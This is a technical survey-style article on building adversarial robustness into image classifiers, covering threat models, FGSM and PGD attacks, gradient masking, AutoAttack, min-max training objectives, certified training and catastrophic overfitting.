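# Building adversarial robustness into training: adversarial training, min-max optimisation, architecture and hyperparameters compared

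## What proactive defences are and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable parameters. Training adjusts those parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the correct labels. A trained network can classify almost every ordinary test picture correctly and still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose, within stated limits, so that a model gets them wrong. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers under such alterations.

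*A unifying Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) sorts defences by when they act. A proactive defence changes how engineers design or train the model, before any attacker appears. A reactive defence works on inputs or predictions while the model is in use. The main proactive defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples. A typical reactive defence is purification, in which a second, generative model removes suspected tampering from each image before the classifier receives it. Purification adds computation to every classification, whereas adversarial training adds it mainly during training.

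*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains a well-known adversarial example, reprinted in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). Goodfellow and colleagues shifted each colour value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A person cannot tell the two pictures apart, but the classifier GoogLeNet labelled the altered one a gibbon.

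To explain why such small changes can fool a network, Goodfellow and colleagues started with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose the input has n values, the weights have average size m, and the attacker moves each value by ε in whichever direction raises the sum. The sum then grows by εmn. The total effect therefore increases with n, and even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Random noise of the same size does far less harm because its effects on the sum tend to cancel. They argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same attack to work, and it did work in their experiments.

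### Threat models

A claim of robustness means little without a definition of the attacks it covers. A threat model provides this definition by specifying what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows.

For images, the usual threat model lets the attacker change any colour value as long as the total change stays within a perturbation budget, written ε. The size of the change is commonly measured by either the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value, or the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms permit quite different attacks. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by about 0.03. In an image with 3,072 values, shifting all of them by that much gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5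 would instead let the attacker change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit, if all the others stayed the same.

Most of the evidence on robustness comes from two labelled image datasets. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. ImageNet, in its usual benchmark form, has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) fix the ℓ∞ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Following earlier work, they choose budgets small enough that no change within them should alter an image's true label. They concede that resistance to such changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, since a real attacker might rotate or recolour the image, or paste a patch onto it.

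The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture, parameters and defence. A transfer-based attacker has no access to the target, so they build adversarial examples on a substitute network. These examples often fool the target too, because networks with different architectures or training data tend to misclassify the same altered inputs. A query-based attacker submits inputs to the target and uses its outputs, which may be scores for every class or only the final decision. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against its white-box attacker and 64% against weaker attackers who relied on transfer. Research on defences mostly assumes a white-box attacker, because a defence that depends on secrecy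 fails once an attacker learns the secret.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that it still classifies correctly under a named attack. For example, if a network classifies 900 of 1,000 clean test pictures correctly, and 500 of those remain correct after the attack, its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 50%. The 100 pictures it got wrong from the start also count as failures under attack, because the attacker may leave a picture unchanged.

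The 50% is an upper bound, as is any robust accuracy measured only with attacks. An attack that finds an adversarial example proves that the picture is vulnerable, but an attack that finds nothing may have missed one. If a better attack fools the network on 60 more pictures, robust accuracy drops to 44%, and no further attack can raise it. Finding the true figure would require checking every permitted change to every picture, and Croce and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard (in practice, out of reach at scale) even for networks with a single layer. Mathematical proof can provide a lower bound. If someone proved that no permitted change alters the answer on 300 of the pictures, the true robust accuracy would lie between 30% and 50%.

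### FGSM and PGD

Training a network adjusts its parameters to lower the loss on fixed pictures. A white-box attack instead adjusts a picture to raise the loss, leaving the parameters unchanged. Both use the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each number being adjusted.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

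Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters, L the loss and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the picture. The sign function keeps only the sign of the gradient for each colour value, so every value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

One large step can overshoot, because the gradient describes the loss only near the starting point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

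xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255, ten steps in the same direction would move a value 20/255 from the original, but the projection limits the change to 8/255. The search usually starts at a random point inside the budget. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker replaces the sign of the gradient with the gradient itself, scaled to length one.

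*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* made accuracy under PGD the standard measure of robustness, and researchers now routinely report it beside clean accuracy, according to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026). The same paper warns that the result depends heavily on how the experimenter configures the attack. An attack with too few steps or the wrong step size makes a network look more robust than it is.

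### Gradient masking and the re-evaluation of 2018

PGD relies on gradients that lead towards adversarial examples. A defence may make these gradients uninformative without removing the adversarial examples, a problem called gradient masking. PGD then fails to find them, so measured robust accuracy is high even though the network is as vulnerable as before to attacks that search differently.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without formal proof. They found that seven relied on masked gradients. Some added a step to the network that gradients cannot pass through. Others randomised the input or the network, which made any single gradient unreliable, or used such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanished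 or exploded.

Athalye and colleagues found a way around each obstacle. Where a step had no usable gradient, they ran the network forwards unchanged but replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient backwards. Where a defence used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. An attack designed with knowledge of a particular defence is called an adaptive attack. These attacks completely broke six of the seven defences, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9% when the defences were used without added adversarial training. They partly broke the seventh, reducing its accuracy to 55% on MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits.

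The two papers that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, roughly 8/255, and Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate its claims. It survived because it uses an ordinary network and does not obstruct the attacker's access to the gradient. PGD still fools the network on many pictures, but training against the same kind of search lets it classify the rest correctly. The other paper used a less computationally demanding variant that generated some of its training examples with single-step attacks. It kept only 15% accuracy at about half the budget, so unmasked gradients do not guarantee much robustness.

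Athalye and colleagues also listed reasons to doubt a reported robustness figure: a one-step attack beats a many-step one, an attacker without gradients beats one who has them, or an attack with an unlimited budget does not always succeed.

In response to the criticism, nearly every new defence by 2020 came with some adaptive evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke all thirteen of the recent defences they selected, without needing new techniques. The researchers who proposed these defences had often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

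### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Much of the checking can still be automated. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the standard loss, whose gradient vanishes when a network is extremely confident. One CIFAR-10 network kept 79.67% accuracy against an improved PGD with the standard loss, but 41.16% when the same algorithm targeted several wrong classes in turn, using a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's scores.

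Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with each of those losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the picture. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses only the network's scores, so masked gradients do not hinder it. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of them, by more than ten percentage points for 13. The robust accuracy of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

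The measured robustness of k-Winners-Take-All, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined, fell sharply under stronger attacks. In each layer, the defence keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the input alters which values survive and makes the gradient useless to an attacker. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%. Run alone, the strongest of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks left 32.34%, while Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, left 20.44%. A gradient-free attack doing better is a symptom of this problem with the gradient. When Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack from 30 random starts, accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient-based attacks left.

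RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers with fixed datasets and budgets, applies these tests. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on submitted models and invite outsiders to try adaptive attacks. Its documentation treats the two kinds of test as complementary, and the main figure is the "best known" robust accuracy, the lowest that anyone has obtained for a model. The rules exclude networks that have zero gradients, contain random components or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because no standard test is reliable for them. This excludes many reactive defences. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, reports that Kassis and colleagues found flawed gradients had inflated the reported robustness of purification. It also cites a finding that even TRADES, a well-established variant of adversarial training, masks gradients at some training settings, so proactive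 defences need checking as well.

AutoAttack remains the standard tool on RobustBench, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) confirms. Some researchers shorten it to save computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) dropped FAB, cut the number of steps from 100 to 40 and used a quarter of the test images. As expected, its figures were higher than the leaderboard's, by about half a point. *VanillaBench* (2026) points out that the leaderboard lists only robust models, with no ordinarily trained network for comparison, so readers cannot see how much clean accuracy a defence loses.

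### Four methods that work at different levels

Min-max optimisation, adversarial training, architectural defences and hyperparameter tuning are different kinds of thing, although lists of proactive defences often present them as alternatives. Min-max optimisation is the objective of finding the parameters that minimise the loss when every input carries the worst change the budget allows. Adversarial training is one procedure for approximating that objective. At each step, the training program attacks the current network, usually with PGD, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images.

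Architecture, the arrangement of the network's layers and the operations inside them, determines which functions the network can represent. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a shallow linear model cannot keep its answer constant around each training picture while giving different answers to different pictures, so no training method will make it robust in that sense. A network with a hidden layer and enough units can represent such a function, but training may not find it, and ordinary training does nothing to favour it. Hyperparameters, the settings an engineer chooses before training, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, influence which of the available functions the network learns.

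A robust model normally involves all four. When Croce and colleagues surveyed their leaderboard in 2021, the best entries were still variants of adversarial training with PGD, and the top CIFAR-10 models were very large WideResNets. Improvements over the original method included extra training data, early stopping and averaging the parameters over the course of training. A higher robust accuracy on such a leaderboard therefore cannot be credited to any one of these choices unless an experiment varies that choice alone.

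## Min-max optimisation and how far it can be solved

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on pictures as they are. Mądry and colleagues replaced each picture's loss with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the min-max objective, the inner maximum is the loss L of the network with parameters θ when the image x carries the worst change δ that the budget permits, so solving the inner problem means attacking the network. E averages these worst-case losses over the distribution of images and labels, or in practice over the training set. The outer problem is training, which adjusts θ to make this average as low as possible.

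Because the maximisation is inside the minimisation, the attacker chooses δ after the parameters are fixed. The attacker also chooses a separate δ for each picture, and a white-box attacker can do both. A low enough worst-case loss guarantees robustness on a picture. With cross-entropy, the usual loss, L is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If the worst-case loss is below ln 2, about 0.69, the correct class keeps more than half the probability under every permitted change, so no attack within the budget can succeed.

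### An exact solution for linear classifiers

For a linear classifier with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the inner problem has a formula. The classifier computes w·x, the weighted sum of the inputs, and predicts the sign of the result. Its margin on an example is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. The loss falls as the margin grows, so the worst change is the one from Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about linear models, which moves every input by ε in the harmful direction. Each input i then takes ε|wᵢ| off the margin. The worst-case margin is therefore

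y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights.

Suppose w = (2, −1, 0.5), x = (0.3, −0.1, 0.2) and y = +1. The margin is 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8 and the ℓ1 norm of w is 3.5, so the prediction flips once ε exceeds 0.8/3.5, or about 0.229. At ε = 0.25, the worst change turns x into (0.05, 0.15, −0.05), and the margin becomes −0.075. A single FGSM step finds this change exactly, because the gradient of a linear classifier has the same direction at every input.

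The outer problem is also manageable here. With a standard loss such as the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), the worst-case loss is a convex function of the weights, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. When ε is above 0.1, the minimisation pushes the weight on the second input towards zero, because that input adds only 0.1 to the margin but lets the attacker subtract ε × 1. A classifier with w = (2, 0, 0) has a smaller margin of 0.6, but its ℓ1 norm is only 2, so its prediction on this example is robust up to ε = 0.3.

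### Danskin's theorem and its misuse

Neural networks have no such formula. Training one on the min-max objective requires the gradient of the inner maximum with respect to θ, which seems awkward to find because the worst change itself depends on θ. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, often removes this difficulty. Its two main conditions are that the set of permitted changes is compact (closed and bounded), as the ε-box around a picture is, and that the loss is differentiable in θ for every δ, with a gradient that varies continuously in θ and δ together.

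Under these conditions, the slope of the maximum loss in any direction h is the largest value of h·∇L among the changes δ that attain the maximum, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters θ. If only one change attains the maximum, the gradient of the maximum loss is the gradient of the loss at that change. This is why adversarial training can treat the worst change as a constant when it updates the parameters.

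Real networks break the theorem's conditions. Most contain ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and so have a kink where the gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues argued that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. PGD also finds only local maxima, but they argued that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller set of changes, so the update still makes progress against an attacker confined to that set. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply when the inner solution is approximate, but justifies the procedure by its results. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a case in which the approximation could stop training, because a point that isn't a maximiser yields a gradient of zero.

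Mądry and colleagues made a more serious error about ties, where several perturbations maximise the loss equally. They stated, as a corollary of the theorem, that stepping against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient is not zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* that this is false.

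Suppose the loss is δθ, where θ is a single parameter and δ is either −1 or 1. The maximum over δ is |θ|. At θ = 0 both values of δ attain it, with gradients −1 and 1. A step against the gradient 1 makes θ negative, and a step against −1 makes it positive. Both raise |θ|, however small the step. The proof of the corollary correctly shows that a step along the gradient raises the maximum, and then assumes that the opposite step lowers it. That holds for a smooth function but can fail at a kink, where the maximum may rise in both directions.

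With one parameter, θ = 0 is already the best value, so no step could have helped. With two parameters, a helpful step can exist even though neither maximiser's gradient gives it. Let the loss be θ₁ + 3δθ₂, so that the maximum is θ₁ + 3|θ₂|. At (0, 0) the gradients for δ = 1 and δ = −1 are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Subtracting 0.1 times the first gradient leads to (−0.1, −0.3), where the maximum has risen from 0 to 0.8, and by symmetry the second gradient gives the same rise. Subtracting 0.1 times their average, (1, 0), leads to (−0.1, 0), where the maximum has fallen to −0.1.

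Latorre and colleagues based their correction, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), on this idea. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), DDi collects a finite set of adversarial examples and searches for the weighted combination of their gradients that gives the steepest descent.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures. The final losses were nearly equal, but the maxima lay about as far apart as random points in the box. They took this as evidence that PGD solves the inner problem well, since no restart found a much worse change. It is also evidence that many quite different changes are almost equally bad. In the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher presents similar measurements as a sign that the maximiser is typically not unique. Because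 these maxima are only nearly tied, a small enough training step would still lower the maximum loss, but a step of practical size can lower the loss at one bad change while raising it at another.

The gains from the correction were modest. On CIFAR-10, DDi trained more stably than PGD and raised robustness faster early in training in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a common operation that rescales the values inside a network). PGD still did better in networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain why.

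### Lower bounds from attacks, upper bounds from proofs

Even a perfect update rule depends on how well the inner problem is solved. PGD gives only a lower bound on the maximum loss, because it may miss the worst permitted change, and the gap can be sizeable. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network with 92.44% clean accuracy using APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack. When the attack used cross-entropy as its loss, the network still classified 70.28% of the test pictures correctly. When APGD instead targeted individual wrong classes, using a loss based on differences between scores, accuracy fell to 67.29%, but the attack took about seven times as long. The cross-entropy search had therefore missed a successful change on roughly 3% of the pictures. A hybrid that started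 with cross-entropy and then switched to the score-based loss reduced accuracy to 67.44% in about the same time as the cross-entropy attack.

A poor lower bound does more damage in training than in testing because the parameters can adapt to the search. When Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network against FGSM alone, its accuracy was 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. Training had reduced the loss that FGSM could find without reducing the true maximum.

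Certified training minimises an upper bound on the inner maximum, a value that the loss provably cannot exceed under any permitted change to the input. If the bound for a picture is low enough, the picture is certified against every attack that makes only permitted changes, including attacks not yet invented. The simplest way to compute such a bound is interval bound propagation (IBP). It replaces each input value with the interval of values the attacker could give it, then works out, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each value the network computes.

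Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and a budget of 0.1. The inputs lie in [0.4, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.5]. The first layer computes two values:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

For a sum, IBP adds the lower ends and adds the upper ends, so x₁ + x₂ lies in [0.7, 1.1]. For a difference, it pairs opposite ends, so x₁ − x₂ lies in [0.4 − 0.5, 0.6 − 0.3] = [−0.1, 0.3]. ReLU leaves the first interval unchanged and cuts the second to [0, 0.3]. Let the margin of the correct class be h₁ − h₂ − 0.5. The margin is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.3 on the unaltered input, but IBP's lower bound is 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.1. Because this bound is negative, IBP cannot certify the input.

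The input is nevertheless robust. IBP combined the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.4, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.6, so no single input produces both. The true worst margin is 0.1, which the attacker gets by lowering x₂ to 0.3. The logistic loss is 0.554 on the unaltered input and at most 0.644 within the attack budget, while the IBP bound is 0.744. IBP can certify this input only for ε below 0.075, although the prediction holds for every ε below 0.15.

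Errors of this kind build up over many layers, yet tighter bounding methods usually train worse networks. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite two explanations. Tighter bounds can make the training objective discontinuous and harder to minimise, and training with IBP makes the network itself easier to bound. In the example, a single unit computing 2x₂ − 0.5 would give the same margin whenever x₁ is at least x₂, and IBP would compute its worst value, 0.1, exactly. Training with IBP favours this kind of structure, and so rules out many functions that would classify ordinary pictures better.

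*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that certified networks generally do far worse on clean data than conventionally trained ones. Most recent methods try to recover some accuracy by mixing the two kinds of bound. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the loss that PGD finds and the IBP bound. SABR runs IBP on a small box around a point found by PGD, instead of on the whole permitted set. AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, combines IBP with a term that trains the network's outputs on adversarial examples to match the probabilities an adversarially trained teacher network gives for the clean pictures.

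These mixtures minimise quantities that are no longer proved upper bounds. After training, a verifier attempts the proof by splitting the set of permitted changes into smaller cases until it can settle each one. Some cases remain unsettled, and certified accuracy counts only the test inputs for which a proof succeeds.

Comparisons between these methods have also been unreliable. Kaulen and colleagues point out that researchers usually tuned each method to one compromise between clean and certified accuracy, often by hand and without stating what they were optimising. They instead searched automatically for the best range of compromises for each method. Many published settings turned out to be poorly tuned, and recent progress looked much smaller than claimed, especially at larger budgets. SABR tended to do best where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was high.

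### Should attacker and defender share a loss?

The min-max objective describes a zero-sum game, in which whatever the attacker gains the defender loses. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this formulation is wrong when training uses cross-entropy. Both players' real objective is classification error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Because this error jumps between two values and gives no useful gradient, training replaces it with cross-entropy, which is a smooth upper bound on it. This is sound for the defender, because pushing down an upper bound on the error pushes down the error, but the attacker may push up the bound without increasing the error at all.

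An example adapted from theirs shows the problem. Suppose one permitted change to an input makes a ten-class network assign a probability of 0.11 to the correct class, 0.09 to one wrong class and 0.10 to each of the other eight. Another change makes it assign 0.49 to the correct class and 0.51 to one wrong class. The cross-entropy is about 2.21 for the first change and about 0.71 for the second. An attacker maximising cross-entropy therefore picks the first, even though the network still answers correctly and only the second produces an adversarial example.

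Their remedy is to give the attacker a different objective, the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one, which is positive exactly when the wrong class scores higher. The attack, BETA, maximises this difference separately for each wrong class and keeps the most damaging result. The defender still minimises cross-entropy on the resulting picture. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the attack needs nine searches per picture instead of one.

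The argument about attacks is convincing, and is consistent with Al-Najjar and Jelasity's test, in which the cross-entropy search missed 3% of pictures. But AutoAttack already included an attack that fixes the problem, the class-by-class version of APGD. On nine leading CIFAR-10 models, BETA came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's robust accuracy with far fewer steps, and class-by-class APGD did as well or slightly better with the same number of steps as BETA.

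The case for changing the training is weaker. Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, at a budget of 8/255, once with ten-step PGD and once with ten-step BETA. At their best checkpoints, the two versions had nearly the same accuracy under APGD, 44.36% with PGD training and 44.32% with BETA. By the end of training, however, accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack had dropped from 45.91% to 39.45% for the PGD-trained network, but only from 45.22% to 45.00% for the BETA-trained one. They conclude that robust overfitting, the late loss of robustness on test data, comes from the mismatched loss. The size of the effect is uncertain, because in their own results APGD, normally the stronger attack, left the final PGD-trained network with 42.62% accuracy, higher than the 39.45% under PGD.

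Their claim that the substitute loss "voids all guarantees" also goes too far. If the true maximum of the cross-entropy on a picture is below ln 2, no permitted change can fool the network on that picture, whichever loss the attacker uses. The mismatch between the two objectives matters for the many pictures on which training never gets the worst-case loss that low, and it arises only with three or more classes. With two classes, lowering the probability of the correct class always raises that of the other, so both objectives rank every change in the same order.

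### Does the game have an equilibrium?

A different challenge to the zero-sum form is that it may have no equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player would gain by changing only their own. Pinot and colleagues (2020) argued in *Randomization Matters* that no equilibrium exists when both the classifier and the attacker are deterministic. For example, suppose the defender can use network A or network B, both correct on the original picture, and the attacker has one change that fools only A and another that fools only B. If the defender chooses A, the attacker uses the first change. The defender would then prefer B, the attacker would switch to the second change, and the cycle would repeat indefinitely.

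Randomness helps in this case. If the defender tosses a coin to choose a network for each classification, and the attacker must commit to a change beforehand, either change succeeds half the time instead of always. The advantage disappears if some third change fools both networks, and adversarial examples often transfer between networks. It also shrinks if the attacker can submit the same picture repeatedly until the coin selects the network it fools. Random components can also mask gradients, so gains from randomness need to be measured with special care.

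The min-max objective does not require an equilibrium. The engineer deploys a network first and the attacker responds to it, so the best worst-case loss is well defined even if the engineer would choose a different network after seeing the attack. The lack of an equilibrium can, however, undermine alternating training, in which each side repeatedly responds to the other's last move.

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that such alternation may fail to converge even for a linear classifier on data with robust and non-robust features, even though this setting has a unique deterministic equilibrium that is provably robust. Whether a deterministic equilibrium exists therefore depends on the setting.

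Alternating between updating the attack and refitting the classifier could fail if a feature is weakly linked to the correct class and the attacker can shift it by more than its usual value. On the altered data the feature points to the wrong class, so a classifier fitted to that data gives it a weight of the opposite sign. The attacker then reverses the shift, and the next classifier reverses the weight again. Gradient descent on the worst-case margin formula avoids this cycle, because the formula already includes the attacker's best response to every choice of weights, and the weight on such a feature shrinks towards zero. Practical adversarial training lies between these two methods, because it recomputes the attack after every small update to the classifier rather than after a full refit.

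### Distributionally robust optimisation

The objective so far gives the attacker the same budget on every picture. Distributionally robust optimisation replaces the separate changes with a change to the data distribution as a whole:

min over θ of [ max over Q within distance ρ of D of E_Q L(θ, x, y) ]

D is the original distribution of pictures and labels, Q is the attacker's altered version, and E_Q is the average over Q. The maximum is now outside the average. The effect depends on how one measures the distance between distributions. A common choice is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that the data must move to turn D into Q. The attacker is then limited in the average change across all pictures, and can make larger changes to the pictures where they do most harm.

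The prediction for the linear example above flips at about 0.229. Suppose we add a second, equally frequent example with a very large margin. If the attacker can move each example by at most 0.15, neither prediction changes. If 0.15 limits only the average movement, the attacker can leave the second example alone and move the first by 0.30, which flips its prediction and lowers accuracy to 50%. Measuring distance by the largest movement of any single example restores the fixed limit per example used in the formula of Mądry and colleagues.

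*Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) modifies the problem less. It keeps the budget for each picture but has the attacker choose a probability distribution over changes to the picture instead of a single change. If every distribution were allowed, the maximum would stay the same, because the attacker could put all the probability on the worst change. The difference comes from restricting the distributions, for example to those a second neural network can generate. The set of distributions may not be compact, in which case Danskin's theorem doesn't apply directly, so the theory also needs extra assumptions.

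## Adversarial training and how it fails during training

Engineers approximate the min-max objective one batch of pictures at a time. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, one training step with ten-step PGD typically goes as follows:

1. The training program draws a batch of, say, 128 labelled pictures and shifts each one by a random amount within the budget.
2. It attacks the pictures with ten PGD steps of 2/255, leaving the parameters alone.
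3. It computes the loss on the altered pictures, with their original labels, and adjusts the parameters once to lower it.

The program then discards the altered pictures. In the next epoch (the next pass through the training data), it has to attack the originals again, because the network has changed and the old alterations may no longer fool it.

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues trained with FGSM, giving equal weight to the loss on clean images and on altered ones. On MNIST, the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The test used the same one-step attack as the training, so the result didn't show how the network would fare against a stronger one. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues dropped the clean images and trained on PGD examples alone, using seven steps for CIFAR-10. Their wide network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Later work has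 raised robust accuracy well beyond that.

### What the attack costs

An ordinary parameter update runs the picture forwards through the network, carries the gradient backwards through the layers, and computes the gradient for each weight. These three parts take roughly equal compute, so if each counts as one unit, the update takes 3. An attack step takes only 2 because it changes the picture and doesn't need the weight gradients. Ten attack steps and one update therefore take 10 × 2 + 3 = 23 units, about 7.7 times an ordinary update. With seven steps the factor is 5.7. The TRADES loss, which compares the network's outputs on clean and altered pictures, adds one forward pass before the attack and a full pass on the clean picture during the update, which brings the ten-step total to 27 units, or 9 times an ordinary update.

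In *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues avoided most of the extra computation of adversarial training by using each backward pass twice. A backward pass that computes the weight gradients has already carried the gradient almost to the image, so computing the image's gradient takes little extra work. Their program updates the weights and the perturbation together, typically eight times on each batch, and cuts the number of epochs by the same factor. The total computation is close to that of ordinary training. The drawback is that each perturbation comes from the network before its latest update, and the network takes several updates in a row on the same few images.

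In *Fast Is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) went back to a single attack step, which requires 5 units of computation per update, or 1.7 times as much as ordinary training. FGSM training had a poor reputation because the network that Mądry and colleagues trained that way had no robustness to PGD. Wong and colleagues started the step from a random point within the budget and reached 45% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 in six minutes, compared with ten hours for free training. Much of that difference came from a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, which also speed up the other methods. They also identified a failure specific to single-step training, now called catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks partway through a run.

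### Catastrophic overfitting, batch by batch

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. After almost 20 epochs, accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch. Accuracy under FGSM stayed high, so the training program, which used only FGSM, did not detect the collapse. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in each of three runs.

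An epoch here is about 383 batches, so Pan repeated the training and saved the network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, also fell from 0.82 to 0.00. More frequent measurements showed that the cosine began falling 200 to 300 batches before robustness did, a warning that checking once per epoch would miss.

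Once the training attack stops finding adversarial examples, the network is in effect training on harmless noise, which explains why clean accuracy improves. Weak attacks can also miss the collapse. Robust accuracy measured using PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the network. This is gradient masking caused by training alone, without any component designed to obstruct the attacker.

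The collapse is less uniform than it appears from the overall accuracy. About 16% of the pictures that had been robust lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median picture did. Pictures on which the network had the smallest margins tended to lose it first, and the order was similar in a second run (rank correlation 0.48).

### Why a single step stops working

FGSM finds the worst change exactly if the loss is linear within the budget. Its weakness is that the loss may curve. Suppose that, at a distance of t/255 along the FGSM direction, the loss on a picture is

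0.3 + 0.4t − 0.05t²

At the original picture the loss is 0.3 and rising, so FGSM takes its full step of 8/255, where the loss is again 0.3. Halfway along that step, at 4/255, the loss is 1.1, high enough for a two-class network to misclassify the picture. PGD starting from the original picture with steps of 2/255 reaches that point in two steps. Training on the FGSM example does not penalise the high loss at the halfway point, because that point is never used in training.

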